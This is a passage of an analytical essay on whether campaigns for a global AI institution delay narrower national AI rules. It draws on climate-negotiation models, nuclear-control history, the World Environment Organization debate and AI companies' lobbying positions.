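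Stalled talks can also lead people to pursue smaller measures. In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, Cole (2015) says that the lack of progress in global negotiations led scholars to study workable policies below the global level. *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance* describes a similar pattern in practice, as many national, local and private efforts emerged while coordinated global action was still insufficient. This evidence doesn't show how much governments would have done without treaty negotiations.

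### When waiting makes sense

Suppose a narrow rule, such as a duty to audit AI models, would bring a country a benefit of 10 and cost it 6. If a global deal arrives after the country has acted, it pays a further 8, perhaps because its companies have to switch to a different system. Let $p$ be the probability that the government gives to a deal. Acting now is worth

$$10 - 6 - 8p = 4 - 8p,$$

so the government acts only if $p$ is below 0.5. A campaign that raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the value of acting from 1.6 to −0.8, and the government drops the rule.

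Now suppose that early action gains the country 8 if a deal arrives, instead of losing it 8, because negotiators copy rules that already work. The government would pass the cheap rule whatever the value of $p$, so consider a more expensive one that costs 13. Acting is worth $10 - 13 + 8p$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.375, and the same campaign now persuades the government to act.

| If a deal arrives, having acted early | Cost of the rule | Value of acting at $p = 0.3$ | Value of acting at $p = 0.6$ | Effect of the campaign |
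|---|---|---|---|---|
| costs a further 8 | 6 | +1.6 | −0.8 | Stops the rule |
| brings a further 8 | 13 | −0.6 | +1.8 | Brings the rule about |

A campaign that changes expectations only slightly does little harm. If it raises $p$ from 1% to 5%, the value of the cheap rule falls from 3.92 to 3.6, and the government still passes it.

The example so far assumes that the government must act now or never, but it can often wait to see how the talks go. Suppose the cheap rule brings a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, and a conference next year will decide whether there is a deal. If there is a deal, a government that has waited doesn't need its own rule. If there isn't, it passes the rule a year late and gains $9 - 6 = 3$. If the probability of a deal is $p$, waiting is worth $3(1-p)$, which is more than acting now whenever $p$ is above 0.2. A much smaller chance of a deal is therefore enough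 to make the government delay than in the act-now-or-never case, though the delay loses only one year's benefit.

The loss from waiting grows if each failed conference leads to another. With a 30% chance of success each time, this government does better to wait for each of the first four conferences. If all four fail (a probability of about 24%), only six years of benefit remain, and a rule that costs 6 is no longer worth passing. This is a small version of what Ostrom feared. Each delay was reasonable when the government chose it, but together the delays lost it the whole value of the rule.

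### Bargaining before the talks

Economists who study climate agreements think that acting early can weaken a country's position in later negotiations.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, calls this a hold-up problem. In his model, countries first invest in clean energy and then negotiate limits on emissions. For example, suppose a deal will let two similar countries use 10 units of energy each. One has already built 4 units of renewable energy and the other has built 1. The first is allowed to emit 6 units and the second 9, because a tighter limit would hurt the second more and it can refuse to sign. The country that built more therefore bears the full expense of its investment but shares the benefit. If both countries foresee this, both build less. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in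 advantage because they already relied more on renewables.

Harstad finds that countries expecting talks may invest even less in clean energy than countries expecting no agreement. A country that thinks a deal will limit the damage from emissions sees less need for its own clean energy. When investment matters enough, everyone can end up worse off than with no prospect of a deal. This is the theoretical result that best supports the crowding-out claim, because it compares expecting an agreement with expecting none.

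Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, get a more mixed result. In their model, two regions choose their own policies first and negotiate later. Let $D_i$ be what region $i$ gets in the second period if the talks fail, and $D_j$ what the other region gets. Let $S$ be what they get in total from a deal, and $\alpha_i$ region $i$'s bargaining power, which is its share of the gain. Region $i$ then receives

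$$D_i + \alpha_i\,(S - D_i - D_j) = (1-\alpha_i)\,D_i - \alpha_i\,D_j + \alpha_i\,S.$$

The minus sign before $D_j$ means that a region does better in the talks if failure would be worse for the other side. A lax policy now makes failure worse for the other side because it commits the region to more pollution if there is no deal. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship, and it matters most for a region with strong bargaining power. A region with little power gets roughly $D_i$ whatever happens, so it prepares as if the talks will fail. It would pollute more without a deal, so clean equipment is less useful to it.

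Both effects make early policy laxer than it would be if the regions signed a binding deal immediately. But ending a campaign for a global AI body would not produce an immediate treaty, so the relevant comparison for its critics is with a world where nobody expects a deal. Beccherle and Tirole show that delayed talks can lead to either more or less pollution than in that world. In their example of investment in green equipment, regions invest the same amount early on whether or not they expect talks, and the eventual deal then reduces pollution. In a May 2010 draft, they wrote that early effort is always lower than it would be without any negotiation, but they dropped this claim from the version they finished that December.

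The design of an agreement can also affect how much countries invest. Harstad shows that countries invest more if their existing commitments remain in force while they negotiate new ones, provided those commitments are strict. A country that can easily meet the existing limits can reject a bad offer, so investing now strengthens its bargaining position. However, Harstad (2012), in *Climate Contracts*, finds that countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to expiring, because the next negotiation is near.

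European carbon prices suggest that the prospect of a global deal can strengthen an existing policy. Companies in the EU's trading scheme need a permit for each ton they emit, so a higher permit price gives them more reason to cut emissions. According to Beccherle and Tirole, the price fell by 21% in 2009 as a satisfactory global agreement came to look less likely, though they accept that the recession may explain part of that fall. The price fell by 9% immediately after the Copenhagen conference, which ended without binding commitments. This second fall suggests that traders had expected a global deal to make European permits scarcer. If so, the prospect of a deal had given companies that had to buy permits more reason to cut emissions.

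Harstad warns that the world has had only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which are too few to learn much from. The models show how governments could end up waiting, and under what assumptions, but not how often they do.

### Kyoto and the laws that came alongside it

In *The Wrong Trousers* (2007), the British academics Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner blamed the Kyoto Protocol for fifteen wasted years. They claimed that it had become the "sole focus" of climate policy and had made other approaches hard to discuss. They thought its most damaging effect might have been to give the public an illusion of effective action, which calmed political concern. The green-energy nudge in the carbon tax experiments seemed to give participants a similar false hope of a painless solution. Prins and Rayner proposed instead that states, cities and private organisations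 try out policies on a small scale, on the model of American federalism (Mongabay, *Kyoto Protocol is fatally flawed; replacement needed*, 2007).

The "sole focus" claim looks exaggerated given the laws and targets that Prins and Rayner themselves mention, including California's 2006 law, the EU's March 2007 decision to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and the British government's plan to legislate for a 60% cut by 2050. All of these came while governments were still preparing to negotiate Kyoto's successor.

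The EU's target also shows how a government can act before a deal and still have something to offer. The European Commission wanted the 20% cut to go ahead without any new agreement, but thought that a new global agreement should aim for 30%. The EU was still partly waiting, because the extra ten points depended on the talks.

Prins and Rayner doubted that the targets meant much, because they saw no sign that Britain or the EU knew how to meet them. They also cited a parliamentary committee's conclusion that nobody could show that the first phase of the EU's trading scheme had reduced emissions. This is a reasonable objection to counting laws, since a government can pass a law that achieves nothing. But it would support the crowding-out claim only if the laws would have been stronger without Kyoto, and Prins and Rayner offer no comparison that could show this.

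Their case is stronger on adaptation, which means preparing for a warmer climate with measures such as flood defences. They say adaptation was kept out of the discussion until shortly before they wrote, and suggest that activists may have feared it would weaken the will to cut emissions. They quote Al Gore, who in 1992 called adaptation "a kind of laziness". If their account is right, supporters of the main approach held back a useful measure by opposing it, not by making governments wait. Segerie's reluctance to support a weak AI bill raises a similar possibility.

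Most of what Prins and Rayner describe happened after governments had signed a treaty. A campaign for an AI agency that doesn't exist can hardly make people think the agency is already dealing with the problem, unless news coverage exaggerates how close it is to being created.

### Promises abroad and support at home

A signed agreement can also make domestic action more popular. Tingley and Tomz (2019) tested this in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, using the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. In late 2018, after the United States had announced its withdrawal, they asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the country's policy after 2021. Some read that the government had joined and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, while others read that it had refused to join and made no pledge.

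Participants then chose between doing nothing and passing laws that would cut emissions by 25% and add $32 a month to a household's energy costs. The laws were chosen by 64% of participants without a pledge and 78% with one. Pledges raised support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They were most likely to create a majority for policies of moderate cost, since most people accepted cheap policies and rejected very expensive ones whatever the government had promised.

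This is good evidence that an international commitment can increase support for a national law, although the experiment made the connection unusually clear. People in the pledge group read that doing nothing would violate the promise, whereas opponents of a real bill would try to draw attention away from it. Schaffer and Umit's *Public support for national vs. international climate change obligations* found much smaller effects in a Swiss experiment, where describing an emissions target as an international obligation made people rate it slightly more favourably.

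In Tingley and Tomz's experiments, promises that were too large lowered support for ambitious policies that still fell short of the target, while promises that were too small made modest policies look sufficient. If this carries over to AI, voters whose government had promised other countries a halt to all large training runs might think an audit law inadequate. A vague summit declaration might instead make a weak law look good enough.

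Tingley and Tomz had one group read about a government that had joined an agreement and another read about one that had refused to. Neither group read about a government still waiting for negotiations to finish, so the results don't show what happens to support for a national law during that period. A third group could have read that talks were under way and would end in two years. If support for the laws in that group had been below 64%, that would have been direct evidence that the prospect of an agreement makes voters more willing to wait.

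Voters may also want to wait because they don't trust other countries to act. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups had this worry about China. For the climate policy study *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. People in both countries cared about what others contributed, but news of other countries' failures was unlikely to undermine their support for the agreement. Attitudes may differ for AI, where many people see another country's progress as a military threat.

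### Whether AI meets the conditions

A government will delay an AI law in this way only if it thinks that a comprehensive agreement is reasonably likely and that having its own rules will put it at a disadvantage once there is an agreement.

Many governments probably don't expect an agreement, and a minister who doesn't expect one has no reason to delay an audit law. This could change if Guterres's appeal for a global framework led to a conference with a deadline. Ministers would then be in the position of the government in the example that could wait a year, for which a 20% chance of success was enough to justify waiting.

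The disadvantage of acting early depends on the measure. Limits on training runs are the most like emission cuts, and the hold-up problem could be serious for them. The United States and China each want the other's training runs restricted, so a government that limits its own companies before the talks has less left to offer.

Incident reporting benefits a country at home by showing how AI systems fail, whether or not other countries adopt it. The country's regulators would also be useful under a treaty, which would need someone to collect the reports. A country with no leading AI developer has little to bargain with in any case, and Beccherle and Tirole think brinkmanship is likely to disappear for small regions. In their climate model, a weak region that prepares for failed talks invests less in clean equipment. With AI, such preparation could instead mean passing a national law, because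 there would be no international rules to rely on.

Early rules can also shape later ones, as the OECD's definitions did. If a country has already defined a serious AI incident, negotiators may adopt its definition, and its companies would then have little to change. A higher chance of a global deal may therefore be a reason to adopt measures like this one sooner.

The order of agreements may also matter. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev et al., 2020) presents a model in which commitment is costly and few participants commit at first. In the model, starting with regional agreements and switching to global ones at the right time worked better than using either kind alone or both at once. This favours starting with narrow AI agreements, but the model compares types of negotiation, not advocacy, and advocates can prepare for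 a global negotiation before governments are ready to start it.

If a minister says a domestic AI bill must wait for international rules, that is weak evidence that the prospect of an agreement caused the delay. The minister might fear losing companies to other countries, and would then have opposed the bill even if nobody had proposed a global body. The government's behavior after the talks fail would be better evidence, because a government that was waiting for them should take up the bill again, while one that feared competition should find another reason to delay. Researchers could also check whether the same government went ahead with AI bills on subjects the talks did not cover.

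The governments that adopted AI rules in the year after OpenAI's proposal did not wait for a global authority. But few people at the time thought a binding global agreement was close, so these cases don't show what governments would do if one seemed likely. The risk that governments will delay their own rules is greater when a campaign for a global authority is starting to succeed than when few ministers take it seriously.

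Advocates could reduce this danger by asking that any treaty recognise rules countries had already passed. If that lowered the further cost in the example from 8 to 4, acting now would be worth $4(1-p)$ and waiting for the conference $3(1-p)$. The government would then do better to pass its rule immediately unless it was certain of a deal.

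## Nuclear and environmental precedents

Governments have argued before about whether to build one comprehensive institution or several smaller arrangements. After 1945 they discussed putting atomic energy under a single international authority, and from the 1990s some wanted a World Environment Organization. Neither body exists, but both fields have many smaller agreements. Their histories can show whether anyone dropped or postponed a narrower proposal because of the comprehensive one, and whether the narrower proposal had any chance at the time.

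### From exchanging research to owning uranium

American plans for controlling atomic energy grew more ambitious within a few months. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces them from 1944, when the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant proposed international inspections and a free exchange of scientific information. In November 1945 Bush arranged these ideas in stages. A UN agency would first spread basic research, UN inspections would follow, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a modified version to Moscow that December.

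In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers, concluded that inspections would not be enough. Its report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and have a monopoly on all work with military uses. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. Governments could still run civilian power stations under licence. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages and could keep making them until the Authority existed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on punishment.

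Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American position, made the plan harsher. In June 1946 he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto for the Security Council's permanent members. His version returned mining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its scientific progress and its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

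Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December the commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

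### What could have been agreed in 1946

The best argument that the grand plan did damage is that Bush's first stage, an agency for exchanging basic research, could have existed even if governments had never reached the later stages. A State Department version of his plan let them begin one stage before finishing the previous one. The Acheson-Lilienthal report replaced this staged approach with a scheme in which almost everything depended on the Authority. If this argument is right, the alternative was a modest scientific agency, perhaps with some inspections, by the late 1940s. Baruch also made compromise harder by telling the American public and politicians that abolishing the veto was essential.

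This counterfactual is doubtful because both governments would have had to accept the smaller agency. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and saw scientific exchange as a way to extract American secrets. Many American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their shrinking army in Europe, and expected to have a monopoly on it for years. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

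Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would have seen enough to help it plan an attack on Soviet plants. This made Bush's second stage about as unacceptable to Moscow as international ownership was. His first stage required less of the Soviet Union, but the United States would have had to share knowledge with a rival it already suspected of spying.

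A ban on testing was no more promising. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union was racing to build its first bomb and would hardly have agreed never to test it.

*The Baruch Plan*, a study the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on National Security issued before the second round of American-Soviet arms talks in the 1970s, observes that the plan failed and the nuclear arms race followed. That order of events is correct, but it does not show that the plan caused the arms race. Both countries' weapons programmes continued unhindered during the negotiations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Its officials were therefore probably not holding back smaller measures while they waited for a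 deal.

In the one clear case historians have found of competition for effort in this period, a domestic bill drew effort away from international control, which is the opposite of what the critics claim. In 1946 Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run the country's atomic programme. The atomic scientists were the main lobby for international control, but according to the historian Barton Bernstein, they put far more effort into this bill than into analysing the American plan for the United Nations. The bill also divided them, since senior figures such as Oppenheimer had supported an earlier version that most of the younger scientists opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the bill probably made international control more partisan, because Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic question also sided with it on the international one.

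The Atomic Energy Act, the narrower measure, took time and goodwill from the overarching Baruch Plan. Truman signed the act in August 1946, while the plan was still under discussion. The act then made small international steps harder because it stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, its wartime partner.

### The IAEA as the smaller step

The IAEA is now the usual model for an overarching AI institution, but in the 1950s it was the modest alternative. President Eisenhower proposed it in his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it opened in 1957.

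| | Atomic Development Authority (1946) | IAEA (1957) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | Owned by the Authority | Owned by states and companies |
| Dangerous research and production | Reserved for the Authority | Left with states |
| Existing nuclear weapons | Handed over in stages | Kept by the states that had them |
| Main task | Monopoly on military uses of the atom | Promoting peaceful uses, with inspections to detect diversion to weapons |

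Afina and Lewis (2023) write in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil facilities to make sure that states without nuclear weapons do not move material into military programmes. Most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

About ten and a half years passed between the vote on the Baruch Plan and the opening of the IAEA. If the plan caused that delay, it prevented a decade of inspections. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, calls the IAEA much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946 and suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. But even if a small agency was more feasible than a monopoly in 1957, it may not have been feasible in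 1947.

The Baruch Plan should not be blamed for the whole decade it took to create an agency that offered civilian technology in exchange for inspections. Such an agency would have had little to offer in 1947, and several things changed before it was created. Stalin died in March 1953, and in 1954 Congress relaxed the secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share civilian technology. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and engineers were starting to produce electricity from reactors, which gave other countries a reason to want help and accept inspectors.

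The pursuit of a broader agreement did cause a shorter delay. When the United States first approached Moscow about the agency in 1954, the Soviet government answered that states should first renounce the use of nuclear weapons. It dropped this condition within the year and joined the negotiations. The delay lasted months, and it came from a Soviet demand that had nothing to do with Baruch's Authority.

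The proposals of 1944 to 1946 may also have helped, because they had made officials familiar with the idea that an international body could inspect nuclear plants and track uranium. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA as a model for AI and treat the early failures as part of a history that ended in one of the most successful cases of governing a new technology. They accept that twelve years is too long to wait for an AI regime. Their account shows that a smaller plan can succeed after a larger one fails, but it does not show that the IAEA depended on the Baruch Plan.

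### Disarming completely, or testing less

A second grand proposal came in September 1959, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked the UN General Assembly for "general and complete disarmament" within four years. States would keep only the forces they needed to maintain order at home. In September 1961 the American and Soviet negotiators John McCloy and Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for such a treaty. Both governments presented drafts to a new committee of eighteen nations in Geneva in 1962, but no treaty followed.

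The smaller step was a ban on nuclear tests, which had become urgent after an American explosion in 1954 spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. For some years the great powers treated a ban as part of a larger bargain. In 1957, Western governments made a pause in testing conditional on ending the production of material for bombs. Separate talks on testing began only in October 1958, and the United States and Britain dropped the remaining link between a ban and wider disarmament early in 1959.

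At Khrushchev's meeting with President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet side again linked a test ban to broader disarmament, proposing to fold the test talks into the negotiations on general and complete disarmament. This is the clearest example in the nuclear record of a government using a comprehensive proposal to put off a partial one. But the proposal may not have been the real reason for the delay. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built, and a government preparing those tests had strong reason to avoid a ban. By November, the Soviet Union was again proposing a separate agreement on testing.

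Seeking a ban on all nuclear tests was a less sweeping goal, but it may have caused a longer delay. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere if the two sides could not agree on how to check for underground ones. Khrushchev refused and insisted on a complete ban. The talks then stalled over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. In July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, American, British and Soviet negotiators left out underground tests and reached agreement within two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors.

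One interpretation, which favours the critics, is that the world could have had the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1959, and that the demand for a complete ban led to four more years of fallout. The opposite interpretation is that Moscow wanted to go on testing and would have found another objection. In 1963 Khrushchev accepted roughly what he had refused in 1959, but this is compatible with both interpretations, since by then he had carried out his tests and lived through the Cuban missile crisis.

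Proposals for general and complete disarmament also contributed somewhat to narrower measures. Under McCloy and Zorin's principles, governments were to carry out partial measures early, without waiting for the whole programme. The American draft of April 1962 included faster communication between governments, and in June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline. The Geneva committee, created to discuss total disarmament, later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments might have set up another forum just as quickly without the broader proposal, but the committee already existed.

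ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a similar lesson from the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which did not cut existing arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did. ControlAI campaigns for sweeping limits on AI, so its use of the example suggests that advocates of large agreements can also see partial ones as progress.

The nuclear comparison with AI has two limits as evidence about crowding out. First, states controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s and had few civilian uses for it, so there was little narrower regulation for the Baruch Plan to displace. AI is already used across the economy, so a global campaign could take attention from many more measures. Second, the test ban succeeded because each side could check the other's compliance from outside. Zaidi and Dafoe think AI developments are harder to verify this way, so narrowing an international AI agreement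 may not make it easy to reach.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome of a single case, since one large shock could have changed it. The decisions made along the way are better evidence. Of these, the 1961 linkage supports the critics' case, but the scientists' lobbying in 1946 weakens it.

### The campaign for a World Environment Organization

The environmental debate is closer to the present one, because critics made the crowding-out argument explicitly. According to Biermann (2000), the lawyer Daniel Esty proposed a global environmental organisation with far-reaching powers over shared resources, such as the oceans and the atmosphere, in 1994 as a counterweight to the WTO. Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa called for such a body in 1997, and the French prime minister Lionel Jospin did so in 2000, as Down To Earth's *Symbolic solution?* reports.

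Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, answered in 2003 that the debate had misdiagnosed the problem. He thought the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a small body founded in 1972, was being blamed for failures that were not its fault. Governments lacked the will to cooperate and to pay for what they had agreed, and the bargain that rich and poor countries had struck at the 1992 Rio conference was falling apart. Najam argued that a new organisation would fix none of this and that discussing one was likely to distract people from it. Juma (2000), in *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance*, had already said that there was no time to waste on a costly and divisive structure that would add another layer of bureaucracy.

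Oberthür and Gehring (2004), in *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, turned the complaint into an argument about returns. They considered three versions of the organisation:

- An umbrella over the existing treaties, which left their decision-making alone, would change almost nothing.
- A body modelled on the WTO would combine many subjects in one negotiation. This would slow agreement down and give little extra power to enforce it, since no country can sensibly punish another for polluting the air by refusing to protect the ozone layer.
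- A body with majority voting and strong enforcement, like the European Union, might do considerable good, but governments would not give up the necessary powers.

Oberthür and Gehring concluded that political resources would achieve more if devoted to the existing treaties. If they were right about all three versions of the organisation, campaigning for it had little value. But, like the critics who want AI policy staff to change projects, they did not ask whether the campaigners would otherwise have worked on the treaties.

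### What the debate displaced

Najam's argument assumes that diplomats and experts would otherwise have spent those years on money, trust and carrying out existing agreements. Some evidence supports him. Najam, Papa and Taiyab (2006), in *Global Environmental Governance*, report that the reform debate had focused "overwhelmingly" on UNEP, although environmental work had spread far beyond it. Their own study may be an example, since they call action within countries "the ultimate key" to improvement but leave most of it out because the mandate that came with their Danish government funding was about global institutions.

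The same study also suggests that debate about a large institution can lead experts to study smaller reforms. The Danish government had asked for help making sense of the many proposals, including one for a world organisation, and the study produced a list of practical steps that would work with the existing bodies. The preface to Charnovitz's *A World Environment Organization* says that the United Nations University likewise began a two-year project in response to calls for analysis of both the current system's weaknesses and the proposals for reform. *Whither MEAs?*, a paper on multilateral environmental agreements, says that the debate about trade and the environment had broadened in places into a discussion of how to strengthen those agreements.

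Treaty-making also continued. Oberthür and Gehring cite counts of more than 125 environmental regimes by the Rio conference and about five new agreements a year afterwards. Governments adopted conventions on trade in hazardous chemicals in 1998 and on long-lasting pollutants in 2001, when the campaign was at its most active. Both negotiations had begun earlier, so the campaign didn't prompt them, but it evidently didn't prevent them. Najam could reply that signing treaties was never the problem. His complaint was about carrying them out, which a count of agreements doesn't measure.

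Some supporters of the organisation replied that the long search for general principles of sustainable development had already taken attention from practical ways of improving the environment, which a new body could supply. *Reform of International Institutions*, a Commonwealth volume, concedes that the debate may look like a pedantic dispute about hierarchies, but argues that the existing structure had real shortcomings in dealing with global pollution. Esty (2013) wants stronger global institutions as one tier among several and does not propose handing cross-border problems entirely to international authorities.

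Najam and his co-authors concede part of this reply, writing that the fragmented system needed so much maintenance, and duplicated so much work, that it distracted from improving the environment. One of the book's prefaces mentions a colleague's list of more than 500 agreements, and another describes the many meetings and national reports that such agreements require. Officials can therefore lose time to many narrow measures as well as to a campaign for one broad institution. A fair estimate of the time lost to the campaign would subtract whatever time a central body might have saved them.

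### What governments adopted instead

Governments chose to strengthen UNEP in steps. In February 2001 its Governing Council set up a group of ministers to analyse the options (Ulfstein 2003). Calls for a full organisation continued, and before the Rio+20 conference of 2012 the European Union and many African governments supported turning UNEP into a specialised UN agency. The United States and others opposed this. The conference instead agreed to open UNEP's governing body, which then had 58 members, to every UN member state, and promised UNEP more secure funding.

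This looks like crowding in, since the smaller reform was what the two sides could agree on after one of them had asked for more. Without the larger demand, governments might have left UNEP as it was, or they might have reformed it sooner because nobody was holding out for an agency. The first seems more likely, because the governments that pressed for an agency also pressed for a stronger UNEP, and the opponents had little reason to offer anything unprompted. This is an inference from the form the compromise took, though, and other pressures were at work. *Whither MEAs?* lists the European Union's discussion of a world organisation in 2000 as one of several initiatives within eighteen months to improve environmental governance. Dissatisfaction with the existing system could have produced both the campaign and the reforms.

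The reform was also slow. The decision at Rio+20 came fifteen years after the four governments' call in 1997, and it did not end calls for a global environmental organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Power of Formation* (2023) makes a new case for one. Other institutions changed during those fifteen years without such an organisation. By 2007 the World Bank and the UN Development Programme routinely considered the environment in their decisions, although *International Organizations and the Global Environment* (Stephan and Zelli, 2007) describes their sincerity as variable.

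The proposed environmental organisation would have rearranged a field full of treaties, secretariats and experienced negotiators, whose time the proposal could clearly take up. International AI governance has far fewer of these, so a campaign for a central body has less established work to interrupt, but the few people who do that work may be harder to replace. The environmental campaign also took place mostly among ministers, diplomats and academics, so it provides some evidence about how experts and officials divide their time, but very little about what happens when campaigners take a demand for a global institution to the public.

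## Company calls for a global body and company positions on narrower rules

Some of the calls for a global AI body have come from the companies it would regulate. Critics can reasonably suspect deflection, since a company can endorse a distant institution without giving up much, then use it to argue against binding rules that are closer to adoption.

Suppose a strict global agency would cost a company 100 and has a 1% chance of being created, while a national audit law would cost it 10 and has a 50% chance of passing. If the company's endorsement raises the agency's chance to 1.5%, its expected cost rises by 0.5. If the endorsement also lowers the law's chance to 40% by convincing some legislators that the problem is being handled, the company's expected saving is 1. The company would lose money overall if the law's chance fell by less than 5 points, or if the endorsement made the agency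 much more likely. The tactic therefore suits only proposals that few people expect to succeed.

A company could make the same endorsement sincerely. A national law restricts the company but not its foreign competitors, whereas a global agency might restrict them all.

### What would count as evidence

A company would be engaging in deflection if it supported a global body while opposing or weakening a specific narrower measure in the same period, and linked the two, for example by telling legislators to leave the matter to the future agency. Without that link, the company may simply like one proposal and dislike the other.

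This test concerns a company's motive, and it can miss a company that makes the argument only in private. It doesn't show whether an endorsement had any effect, because a minister could put off a law because of a sincere endorsement or ignore a cynical one. If an official dropped a rule and gave the company's proposal as the reason, that would be good evidence of an effect.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

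OpenAI published its proposal for an agency like the IAEA on 22 May 2023. It justified exempting less capable models from licences and audits by saying that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. It added that applying similar standards to existing systems would water down the focus on superintelligence. This comes close to linking the call for a global body to a position on narrower rules, because it uses the need to concentrate on future systems as a reason to regulate current ones lightly. But the proposal did not mention the AI Act or any other bill.

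A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents TIME had obtained from the European Commission. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent a seven-page paper that September. They argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a category that brings duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. They also opposed an amendment that would have put systems in this category if their text or images could pass for human work. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave makers of large general models a shorter list of duties.

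Perrigo quotes Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights as saying OpenAI "got what they asked for". But OpenAI made these arguments at least eight months before it proposed the agency, and Perrigo reports no mention of an international body in them. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the act's demands on large AI providers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to meeting the condition on timing in May 2023. He told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the EU's AI Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning. If he meant this as pressure, it was a direct threat, and he did not suggest that Europe should wait for a global agency.

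In the same month, Altman also asked the US Congress for a national agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most powerful models. Quartz reported that he wanted safety standards and auditing requirements as well. A company trying to avoid all binding rules would be unlikely to ask for a licensing agency in its own country. Under both his requests to Congress and OpenAI's proposal for a global agency, the strictest rules would apply only to the most powerful systems. That suited a company selling less powerful ones, but a national agency with a high threshold would have protected those products just as well as a global one.

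Altman also combined the two subjects in a 2024 article. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted that he proposed new models for global governance, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. This is a general preference for light regulation and doesn't identify a measure that the global proposal was meant to replace.

### The India AI Impact Summit

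Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but only Altman called for a global body, so treating the speeches as a joint call would exaggerate the industry's support for one. Altman said the world urgently needed to regulate AI and suggested something like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Hassabis praised the summit as a platform for international cooperation, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Summit a critical platform at pivotal moment* (2026). Amodei urged companies to share data on AI's economic effects, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*.

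Altman's position had changed since the previous year, when he warned that regulating too tightly could hold the United States back in the AI race, according to Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). His proposal also had little prospect of American support. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI, the BBC reported from the summit. Brookings (2026) thought Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Endorsing an agency therefore had little downside for OpenAI, as the deflection argument would predict. But an American official who rejects global governance can't easily cite a future agency as the reason for leaving AI unregulated.

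Two months later, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit when people could sue AI developers over very large harms, such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect only developers that had not acted recklessly and had published safety reports, among other conditions. Limiting liability can weaken an existing narrower rule, so this case meets two parts of the test. The article mentions no argument from OpenAI that an international agency would make lawsuits unnecessary.

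### Lehane's proposal in May 2026

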